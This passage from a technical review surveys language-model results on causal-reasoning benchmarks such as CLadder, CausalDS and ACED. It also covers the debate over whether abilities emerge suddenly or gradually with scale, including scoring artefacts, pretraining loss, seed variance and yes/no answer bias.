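| o3-mini, four separate prompts | 90.9% | 77.8% | 83.8 | 95.3% |

Curie labeled every claim valid and scored an F1 of 26.4, less than three points below GPT-4. The changes in F1 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 mostly reflect how often each model labeled claims valid, and the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 looks worse than the base models because it used that label less often. The best score in 2023, 33.4, came from BART, an older and far smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

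The reasoning models made the first large advance, but their prompt helped them by telling them to act as experts in the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causes from correlations, and listing its steps. Suppose again that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C. The algorithm first links every pair of variables, then removes the links between independent ones, which leaves A–B and B–C. Next it looks for two unlinked variables with a shared neighbour. A and C are such a pair, and they are independent without holding B fixed, so both arrows must point to B. The third step fills in any other directions that the graph determines, and the fourth checks the claim against all the graphs that remain possible.

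Giving o3-mini each step as a separate prompt raised its F1 by 17.5 points, nearly half the gap between GPT-4 and o3-mini. With separate prompts, o3-mini still missed 22% of the valid claims.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, compared GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on two third-rung quantities. One is the probability of necessity (PN), which CaLM also asks about: the chance that the outcome needed the cause, given that both occurred. The other is the probability of sufficiency (PS), the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred:

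- PN = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- PS = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Their simplest example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 400. X is 1 if the number is divisible by 3, and Y is 1 if it is divisible by 6. We imagine changing X without changing whether the number is even. None of the 66 numbers divisible by 6 would still be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. Of these, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50.

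González and Nori asked each model ordinary questions about the numbers, then counterfactual ones in which it had to suppose that a number was divisible by 3. They calculated PN and PS from the answers. For GPT-4, PN was 0.984 and PS was 0.505, both very close to the true values. GPT-3.5-turbo rarely got the ordinary questions wrong, but it missed more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones.

GPT-4 did not repeat this success on two harder problems, one about whether the sum of three numbers is even and one about sharing out 20 candies. No model came close to both probabilities on either problem. González and Nori describe the pattern as an emerging trend towards reasoning, but three models that differ in size, data and tuning provide little evidence about what drives it. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, so it may have failed partly because it didn't respond to the question.

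PN is also a very demanding measure. González and Nori calculate it with this formula, which is valid when X can only help to bring about Y:

PN = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))) / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The correct PN is (0.165 − 0) / 0.165 = 1. If a model wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of numbers when told to imagine that they are not divisible by 3, its PN falls to (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165, or about 0.70. At 20%, PN is negative, which is impossible for a probability. González and Nori saw both the drop and the negative values when they added random errors to the correct answers. A steady fall in errors from 20% to almost none would therefore look like a jump from an impossible PN to a nearly correct one.

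### CLadder from 2023 to 2026

The original CLadder paper (2023) reported 44% accuracy for Meta's original LLaMA, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 62.0% for GPT-4. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025), GPT-4 scored between 60.6% and 63.0% on each of the three rungs. A prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation raised its overall score to 70.4%. Most of that gain came on the first rung, where it reached 83.4%, while its score on counterfactuals rose only to 62.1%.

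Vamosi and Forkert gave the same 10,112 questions to two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using a similar prompt. Qwen3 scored 84.2%, and a model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. After the two models criticised each other's answers, their scores rose to 89.4% and 87.5%. Both still did worst on counterfactual questions, scoring about 80%.

Accuracy rose here while model size almost certainly fell, since Vamosi and Forkert put GPT-4 at around a trillion parameters. The smaller models had newer training data and had learned to reason at length. They may also have seen CLadder during training, since it had been public for more than a year when they came out.

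Clarke and colleagues, in October 2026, published the longest series on a single set of CLadder questions, using the new ones they had generated.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 70.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
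| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

GPT-4 scores higher here than in the original paper, probably because the mix of questions and the prompt differ, so we can't safely combine the two sets of results into one trend. Within the table, the accuracy of direct answers rose by about ten points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, nearly three years later. Letting GPT-5.5 reason before answering added 13 points with no change in size or training data. Newer models did not always score higher, as GPT-5.6 Luna's 66.7% was below the score of the 2023 GPT-4.

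In the study by Yu and colleagues, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on 100 CLadder questions, about the same as GPT-5.5's 94.7%. CLadder can therefore barely distinguish the best models from each other or from people.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions about an average treatment effect give the chance of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. When nothing confounds the treatment, that comparison is the correct calculation, but a model can make it without using the graph. In the hospital example, comparing 0.72 with 0.58 in the same way would make a helpful drug look harmful.

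A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, was trained on surface features of the questions to test how well they predict the answers. These features included question length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The classifier scored 86.8%, higher than every GPT model that answered directly.

They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Everyday knowledge might explain some of this, since many of the stories have plausible causes and effects. A model can therefore get much of its score without the calculation that CLadder is meant to test. Small changes in wording could also change individual answers. GPT-5.2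 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong once Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working".

But shortcuts of this kind do not explain every result. On counterfactuals where the causes fully determine the outcome, the random forest got 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0%. The random forest did better on collider questions. One of these says that talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions and are negatively correlated among those admitted, then asks whether talent affects effort. The official answer to such questions is always that there is no effect, so the random forest scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, even with reasoning, scored 69.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had simply learned CLadder's patterns, it should have done best on these questions, because their pattern is the easiest to learn.

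Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a set of yes/no counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every GPT model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take these results as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise. But it's odd that models as different as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a few points of each other, and the wording of CounterBench's questions or the way its answers are defined could partly explain this.

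### Deciding whether the data can answer the question

Models neared the maximum score on COPA, the test of everyday causes, before they did on CLadder. By 2024, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family had scored 96.0% on COPA but only 56.0% on CLadder in Yu and colleagues' study. Models can still improve on METER, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro trail people on counterfactuals. Newer tests add a different difficulty by giving models data to analyse instead of a short list of probabilities.

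*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models as agents that can write and run code over several steps. Each task pairs a story that implies a causal graph with a table of data generated by a hidden SCM. For some questions, the graph and data don't determine an answer, and the correct response is to decline. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. Although the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, it can't be used to determine irrigation's average effect on erosion, because the farmers who respond to the subsidy may have different soil from those who don't.

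All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging whether a question had an answer. The pass rate below is from the harder of two exams and covers questions that can be marked right or wrong, including those the model should decline to answer.

| Model | Pass rate, hard exam |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% |
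| GLM 5.3 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.4% |

The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could determine an effect when it couldn't, usually because of something like the subsidy. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

Estimating uncertainty was the weakest skill for every model. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but the models' intervals contained it less often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. This is why GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam despite its pass rate. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, came first because it estimated effects better from badly measured data.

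### Choosing the experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) makes the model decide what evidence to collect, whereas *CausalDS* supplies the data. In the main part of the *ACED* benchmark, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has begun to perform badly. The model sees about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal the answer.

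The benchmark then tests the recommended fix in a simulation of the hidden SCM. It accepts the fix only if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix and the language model also explains the mechanism. The explanation must identify which measurement marks the hidden cause and which ones only correlate with the damage.

A second part poses causal questions and decisions directly, and the model collects data to answer them within four turns. The simplest are yes/no questions about a stated effect or probability. The table gives results for five of the models. The second-part results come from an agent that handles planning, analysis and experiment design in separate stages.

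| Model | Simple questions | Harder questions and decisions | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 41% | 43% |

The two GPT models are the best at repairs and the worst of the five at answering questions. Both rise to 77% on the harder questions with a simpler agent that plans and analyses in a single prompt, so part of their weakness comes from the software around the model. The repair scores are noisy because each run covers only 54 systems. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs.

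Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also traced where the repairs went wrong. GPT-6 Astra individually tested a control that affected the cause in 94% of its first-run investigations, but tried a working fix in only 50%. When it didn't find one, it was usually missing the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 fell behind at the earlier step, individually testing such a control in only 59% of its investigations. Across all twelve models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

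Some of these failures come from poor record-keeping. The standard setup shows a model only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history of its investigation, its rate of accepted repairs rose from 41% to 56%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose by 13 points when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, found a working fix in 53% of systems. A simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found one in 51%, but it was poor at explaining the mechanism. Neither the model nor the procedure could handle systems where two independent causes each produced part of the damage. No model fixed more than 6% of those systems, or of systems where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

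## Whether the transition is sudden or gradual

A threshold marks a real boundary if the ability appears suddenly, but mostly reflects the accuracy level a researcher chose to define it if the ability grows gradually. The case for sudden change comes mainly from examples that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022. One was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

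### BIG-bench's causal tasks

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks by hand from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests that many researchers contributed to. They classed 67 of them as emergent, with a sharp rise from near-random scores. Other tasks improved smoothly or stayed flat, with no model beating chance. Three of the tasks are about causes:

| Task | What the model must do | Class |
|---|---|---|
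| Cause and effect | Tell which of two events caused the other | Smoothly increasing |
| Causal judgment | Say how a typical person would answer a causal question about a short story | Emergent with PaLM |
| CRASS | Choose what would have happened if one thing had been different | Emergent with PaLM |

Some causal tasks show a sudden transition and others a gradual one. Tasks that contributors had tagged "causal reasoning" did not have a particularly high share of emergent cases.

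PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion model beat chance but GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Neither causal judgment nor CRASS is on the list, which implies that PaLM beat chance on both only at 540 billion.

Deciding which tasks were emergent took some judgement, because Wei and colleagues did not define "near random" numerically. Two of them had to agree before a task counted as emergent. CRASS is also so short that a slow rise from 25% to 30% would have been hard to tell from guessing.

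### How all-or-nothing scoring makes jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer needs k steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens on the others. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

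accuracy = p^k

If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, this is the score. The average number of wrong steps is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. With eight steps, the two measures look very different:

| Chance of getting each step right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 1.6 |
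| 0.90 | 43% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.4 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 5 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 37. A short test exaggerates the contrast. At p = 0.5, a model has about a two-in-three chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss on each token, −log p, falls as a power of its number of parameters N, so that −log p = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Accuracy is then exp(−k(N/c)^α). Changing k shifts this curve sideways on the charts' logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. If α = −0.5, for example, an eight-step question needs a model 64 times as large as a one-step question does to reach the same accuracy, but accuracy on both rises from 6% to 66% over a 48-fold increase in size. Under this formula, all-or-nothing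 scoring therefore mainly delays the rise. The one-step curve looks smoother because its flat part falls at model sizes too small to have been tested. A causal test with longer calculations would have its threshold at a larger model size, even if the model's skill at each step had improved at the same pace.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped between sizes, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by the number of token changes needed to correct them. On a larger test set, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The researchers also produced jumps in the scores of image-recognition models that had improved smoothly, by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

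The formula does not directly cover multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. These have a different all-or-nothing rule. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If all the questions were equally hard, models would start answering them correctly at the same size, and accuracy would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under either this rule or exact matching of the answer text. When they re-scored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

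Schaeffer and colleagues could not do the same for causal judgment or CRASS, because the ability to do those tasks emerged only with PaLM, and Google had not released PaLM's outputs. They also say that some abilities may really emerge suddenly.

### A counterfactual in eight steps

The hospital example shows how the formula would apply to a causal question. A patient took the drug and recovered, but we don't know how ill she was. How likely is it that she would have recovered without the drug? In the SCM from the first section, where treatment never harms, the calculation can go like this:

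1. Recognise that the question is about what would have happened to this patient, and not about how untreated patients fared.
2. Find how many treated severe cases recovered: 400 × 0.5 = 200.
3. Do the same for mild cases: 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Find what share of the 200 would have recovered anyway: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
5. Find the same share for the 90: 0.8 / 0.9 = 8/9.
6. Multiply for the severe cases: 200 × 0.8 = 160.
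7. Multiply for the mild cases: 90 × 8/9 = 80.
8. Divide the totals: (160 + 80) / (200 + 90) = 0.8276.

On CaLM's numerical questions, a model would normally get no credit if it made a mistake at any step. If its accuracy on each step rose from 70% to 90%, its accuracy on an eight-step question would rise from 6% to 43%. In a yes/no version, the model could guess whenever its calculation failed, so its accuracy would rise from 53% to 72%. The effect of compounding per-step accuracy p over k steps (p^k) is still there, but it looks about half as large.

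The steps are not independent in practice. A model that misreads the question at step 1 may report the recovery rate among untreated patients, 0.72, and never begin the other steps. Errors then cluster on the same questions. If a model gets each of the eight steps right 90% of the time, its score can range from 20%, when no two errors fall on the same question, to 90%, when all the errors fall on the same tenth of the questions. The formula gives 43% because it assumes the steps are independent.

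The steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets each of the seven arithmetic steps right 99% of the time, while its success at step 1 rises from 10% to 90%. Step 1 alone then raises accuracy from 9% to 84%. If models came to recognise counterfactual questions suddenly, the jump in accuracy would be real. The p^k argument cannot rule this out, because it assumes that p improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues had similarly objected in 2022 that scoring only the final answer does not explain why the intermediate steps improve when they do.

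A model that writes out its reasoning may also catch and correct a mistake, and on a yes/no question two mistakes can cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false for tokens too, but note that the formula still roughly matches the published curves.

Partial credit can also mislead, because an answer with most of its tokens right can still be badly wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. In a causal question the result can be worse. If the average treatment effect is −0.14 and a model answers 0.14, the missing minus sign makes a harmful drug look helpful. A smooth curve under partial credit may show that answers look increasingly right well before the model can do the calculation.

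### Accuracy plotted against pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found turning points that did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss instead of model size. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so it falls as the model's predictions improve. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on twelve datasets.

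On eight of the datasets, accuracy rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then accuracy climbed gradually. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

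This makes a threshold in parameters depend on the amount of training. Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters, for a fixed amount of training text, as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears once loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it satisfies

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Different training data would change the constants and therefore the size. The loss threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which two models adapted to a new language had the same loss but performed very differently on other tasks.

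To check whether the scoring method had produced the turning point, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability the models gave the correct option stayed flat, then turned upward at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement means little. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models passed that level near the turning point.

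Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA results. They read the published chart as showing that only the largest LaMDA model beat the Brier score of a uniform guess. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA, where the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew and separated only at a certain size.

The reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is strongest for multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues did not re-score the maths problems, which take several steps and give credit only for the final answer, so p^k could still explain why those scores stayed near zero for so long. Even on the exams, they found that improvement began suddenly but then continued gradually, which is a weaker result than a jump from chance to competence.

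None of the twelve datasets is a causal benchmark. The closest is probably HellaSwag, in which a model predicts what is most likely to happen next in an everyday scene. Accuracy on it rose smoothly from the beginning, as it did on BIG-bench's cause-and-effect task.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Average accuracy can also stay flat because changes on different questions offset each other. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on hard questions fell and then rose, while accuracy on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed flat until accuracy on easy questions began to improve again.

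Causal tests could produce a flat stretch in a similar way. Say half the questions in a yes/no test have no confounder and the other half are like the hospital example, where severity reverses the comparison. A model that guesses scores 50% on both halves. A better model that compares the two recovery rates in the data gets every unconfounded question right and every hospital question wrong, so its total is still 50%. A model that learns to adjust for severity scores 100%. The total would stay flat and then jump, even though learning to compare recovery rates was partial progress. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would show that progress.

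### Training runs that succeed and training runs that fail

Most curves of accuracy against model size show one training run per size. Each run starts from random numbers set by a seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times, changing only the seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

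At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As size increased, more runs succeeded, and the successful ones became more accurate. Both changes were mostly gradual, though the most common score jumped. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on luck.

Averaging over training runs can make a split between success and failure look like gradual improvement. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 80%, and the share of successful runs at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 8% to 72%, but no single model scores 40%. One run at each size might give 0%, 0%, 80%, 80% and 80%, which looks like a sharp threshold at the third size. Another set of runs could put the threshold at the second or fourth.

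The split remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. When they varied depth, no model with one or two layers succeeded at the long additions, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most three-layer runs still failed, so success became typical only at a larger size than the one where it first became possible.

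Because retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others 25% or more. Guessing would give 25%, so the copies near 0% had failed to produce valid answers. The split therefore depended mostly on whether a copy had learned the answer format, and the same could happen on a multiple-choice causal test.

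Their grammar experiment is closer to causal reasoning. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler rule based on word order. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Most six-layer models always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the word-order rule. Similarly, comparing recovery rates directly gives the same answer as adjusting for a possible confounder when nothing confounds the treatment. A model that had seen few confounded cases in training might settle on either method, partly by chance.

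### Thousands of models on one leaderboard

Studying many models together also reduces the role of luck. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 re-analysis by Sun and Wang of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve showed a sharp transition. Accuracy changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024), which uses the same statistical methods and appears to be an earlier version of the study, also disputes the usual assumptions about emergence.

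Although Sun and Wang tested an impressive number of models, their method is not well suited to finding sudden changes. They fitted smooth curves to the scores, so a jump could appear only as a steep section. They also pooled many model families. If one family jumped at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and a third at 13 billion, the combined curve would rise gradually even though each family improved suddenly. The result is good evidence against a single size at which all models acquire an ability, but weaker evidence on whether any one family improves suddenly.

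None of the twelve benchmarks is dedicated to causal reasoning. BBH, a set of 23 hard BIG-bench tasks, includes causal judgment, but a jump on that task alone would barely change the average over all 23.

### Gaps between model sizes

Wei and colleagues' classification is the only part of this evidence that looks at causal tasks individually. Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic and images in their own experiments, while Zhao, Qin and colleagues used counting, addition, grammar and MMLU. These studies show how a jump can arise or disappear, but not whether this happens in causal reasoning.

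The causal tasks in BIG-bench can't show whether the transition is sudden or gradual, because the PaLM models are too far apart in size. On causal judgment and CRASS, the 62-billion-parameter model was near chance and the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it. Between those sizes, accuracy could have jumped at 70 billion parameters or at 500 billion, or risen by the same amount with each doubling. With only one model at each size, either score could also reflect a lucky or unlucky training run.

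The same problem affects the best-known examples of emergence. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step covers almost four doublings in size, so an even rise of 19 points per doubling over that range would fit the figures as well as a sudden jump would.

Statistics that measure sharpness can have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score" that divides the total change in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, and Berti and colleagues object that the original analysis, which used a cutoff of 100, would miss such a case. The score also ignores how far apart the models are in size. For Qwen3's counterfactual results on METER, the score is 4.1, close to the 4 that a perfectly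 even rise over five models would give. For the discovery questions it is 18, mainly because accuracy stopped changing after the second model, which made the typical step tiny.

In the METER results, improvement on counterfactuals therefore appears gradual between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, though there could be a jump in the untested range below 4 billion. Checkpoints from a single training run can be much closer together than these model sizes, as they were in Du and colleagues' experiments.

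## How the form of the question moves the threshold

In BIG-bench's cause-and-effect task, a model has to tell which of two events caused the other, for example whether a vase broke because it fell or fell because it broke. This takes one piece of everyday knowledge, but a tester can ask for it in several ways.

| Form of the question | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
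| Choice | Both events, labelled A and B, and the question of which caused the other | Writing the right letter |
| Yes or no | "Did the vase fall because it broke?" | Writing "no" |
| Open question | "Why did the vase break?" | Writing that it fell |
| Sentence probability | "The vase broke because it fell" and the reverse, with no question | Giving the first sentence the higher probability |

A small base model may have learned that falls break vases and still fail the first form because it doesn't respond with a letter. The last form doesn't require it to follow an instruction. The measured threshold can therefore move even if the tester keeps the facts and variable names the same.

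### Models that lean towards yes or no

On yes/no questions, a model may favour one answer whatever the question, as GPT-3 Curie did on Corr2Cause. Here are the results for a model that always says "yes" to 100 causal pairs and 100 non-causal ones:

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs | 100 | 0 |
| Non-causal pairs | 100 | 0 |

A model that labels every pair causal scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. On a test with mostly causal pairs, it could score much higher.

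The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Let TP and FN be the numbers of causal pairs that the model accepts and rejects, and let FP and TN be the same for non-causal pairs. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers have no relation to the truth scores about 0. (For a model that always says "yes", the formula gives 0/0, which statisticians usually count as 0.)

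*C²P* (2024) reports that GPT models had a slight bias toward answering "no" to causal questions, while Llama models had a slight bias toward "yes". On Corr2Cause, that difference alone would give the GPT models higher accuracy.

### Accepting more explanations as models grow

The clearest evidence that this bias changes with model size comes from *CLEAR-3K*, a set of 3,008 questions from school textbooks and exams. Each one gives an assertion and a reason, and the model must say whether the reason explains the assertion. In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls posture and the coordination of movement. The reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

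The researchers tested 21 models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table covers two of the families and only the 1,895 questions where both statements are true.

| Model | True explanations accepted | False explanations rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12% | 87% | 40% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53% | 68% | 59% | 0.21 |
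| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70% | 68% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 77% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 27% | 73% | 45% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 39% | 83% | 55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 80% | 74% | 78% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 79% | 0.55 |

The smallest models reject most explanations, good or bad, while the largest accept most of the good ones but also about a third of the bad ones. The researchers describe this as a shift from being too sceptical to being too permissive.

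If we measure only accuracy, such a shift could look like a new ability. The reason explains the assertion in 62% of these questions, so always saying "yes" would score 62% and always saying "no" would score 38%. A model that accepted explanations at random would have an expected accuracy of 41% if it accepted 12% of them, as the smallest Llama model does, and 54% if it accepted 66%, as the 70-billion-parameter model does. Its accuracy would rise 13 points with no better judgement, while its MCC would stay at about zero. The actual gain between the two Llama models was 37 points, so the change in bias could account for about a third of it.

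Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 55%, worse than always answering "yes". But it accepts 39% of the true explanations and only 17% of the false ones, so it can tell them apart to some extent, as its MCC of 0.23 reflects.

The bias is easy to miss on questions where one of the two statements is false, because the correct answer is always "no". The smallest Llama model answers "no" to nearly everything, so it gets 93% of these questions right, about the same as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (94%).

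No model scored above 0.55 on the questions with two true statements. Including the questions with a false statement raises the best score to 0.66. The researchers conclude that scaling alone does not enable models to distinguish correlation from causation. That seems too strong, since the MCC rose from about zero to at least 0.50 within both families in the table. Their results do show a plateau among the larger models. Qwen2.5 gained only 0.02 between 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

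The shift in bias doesn't appear in every model family either. Google's Gemma 3 models accepted 87% to 93% of the true explanations at every size tested, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and none rejected much more than half of the false ones.

The researchers think models accept a reason when its meaning is close to that of the assertion. For Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the average similarity was 0.571 for false explanations it accepted and 0.547 for those it rejected. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 0.3 standard deviations, so similarity can explain only a small part of the errors.

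Changing the question format made little difference to how often models mistook true but irrelevant reasons for explanations. The original exam questions have four options, which also cover whether each statement is true. In that format, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made this mistake with 27% of such reasons, compared with 31% in the yes/no format.

### Choosing between two options

A choice between two options removes the bias towards "yes", because the model only has to rank them. A model that rates the right cause as 90% plausible and the wrong one as 70% would choose correctly between them, but if it answers "yes" to anything above 50%, it would accept both. For this reason, accuracy on COPA, the test of everyday causes, can differ widely between the two formats. GPT-4 scored 98.1% when choosing between options and 68.2% when judging each one with a yes or no.

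But the options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may pick the option most similar to the premise. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found that a model could do better than chance on COPA without reading the premise.

In COPA, the cues were single words. In 11% of the training items, only one of the two options contained "was", and that option was correct 62% of the time. When only one option contained "the", that option was wrong 61% of the time. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, on the options with the premises removed. It scored 59.6% on the test items, where guessing would give 50%.

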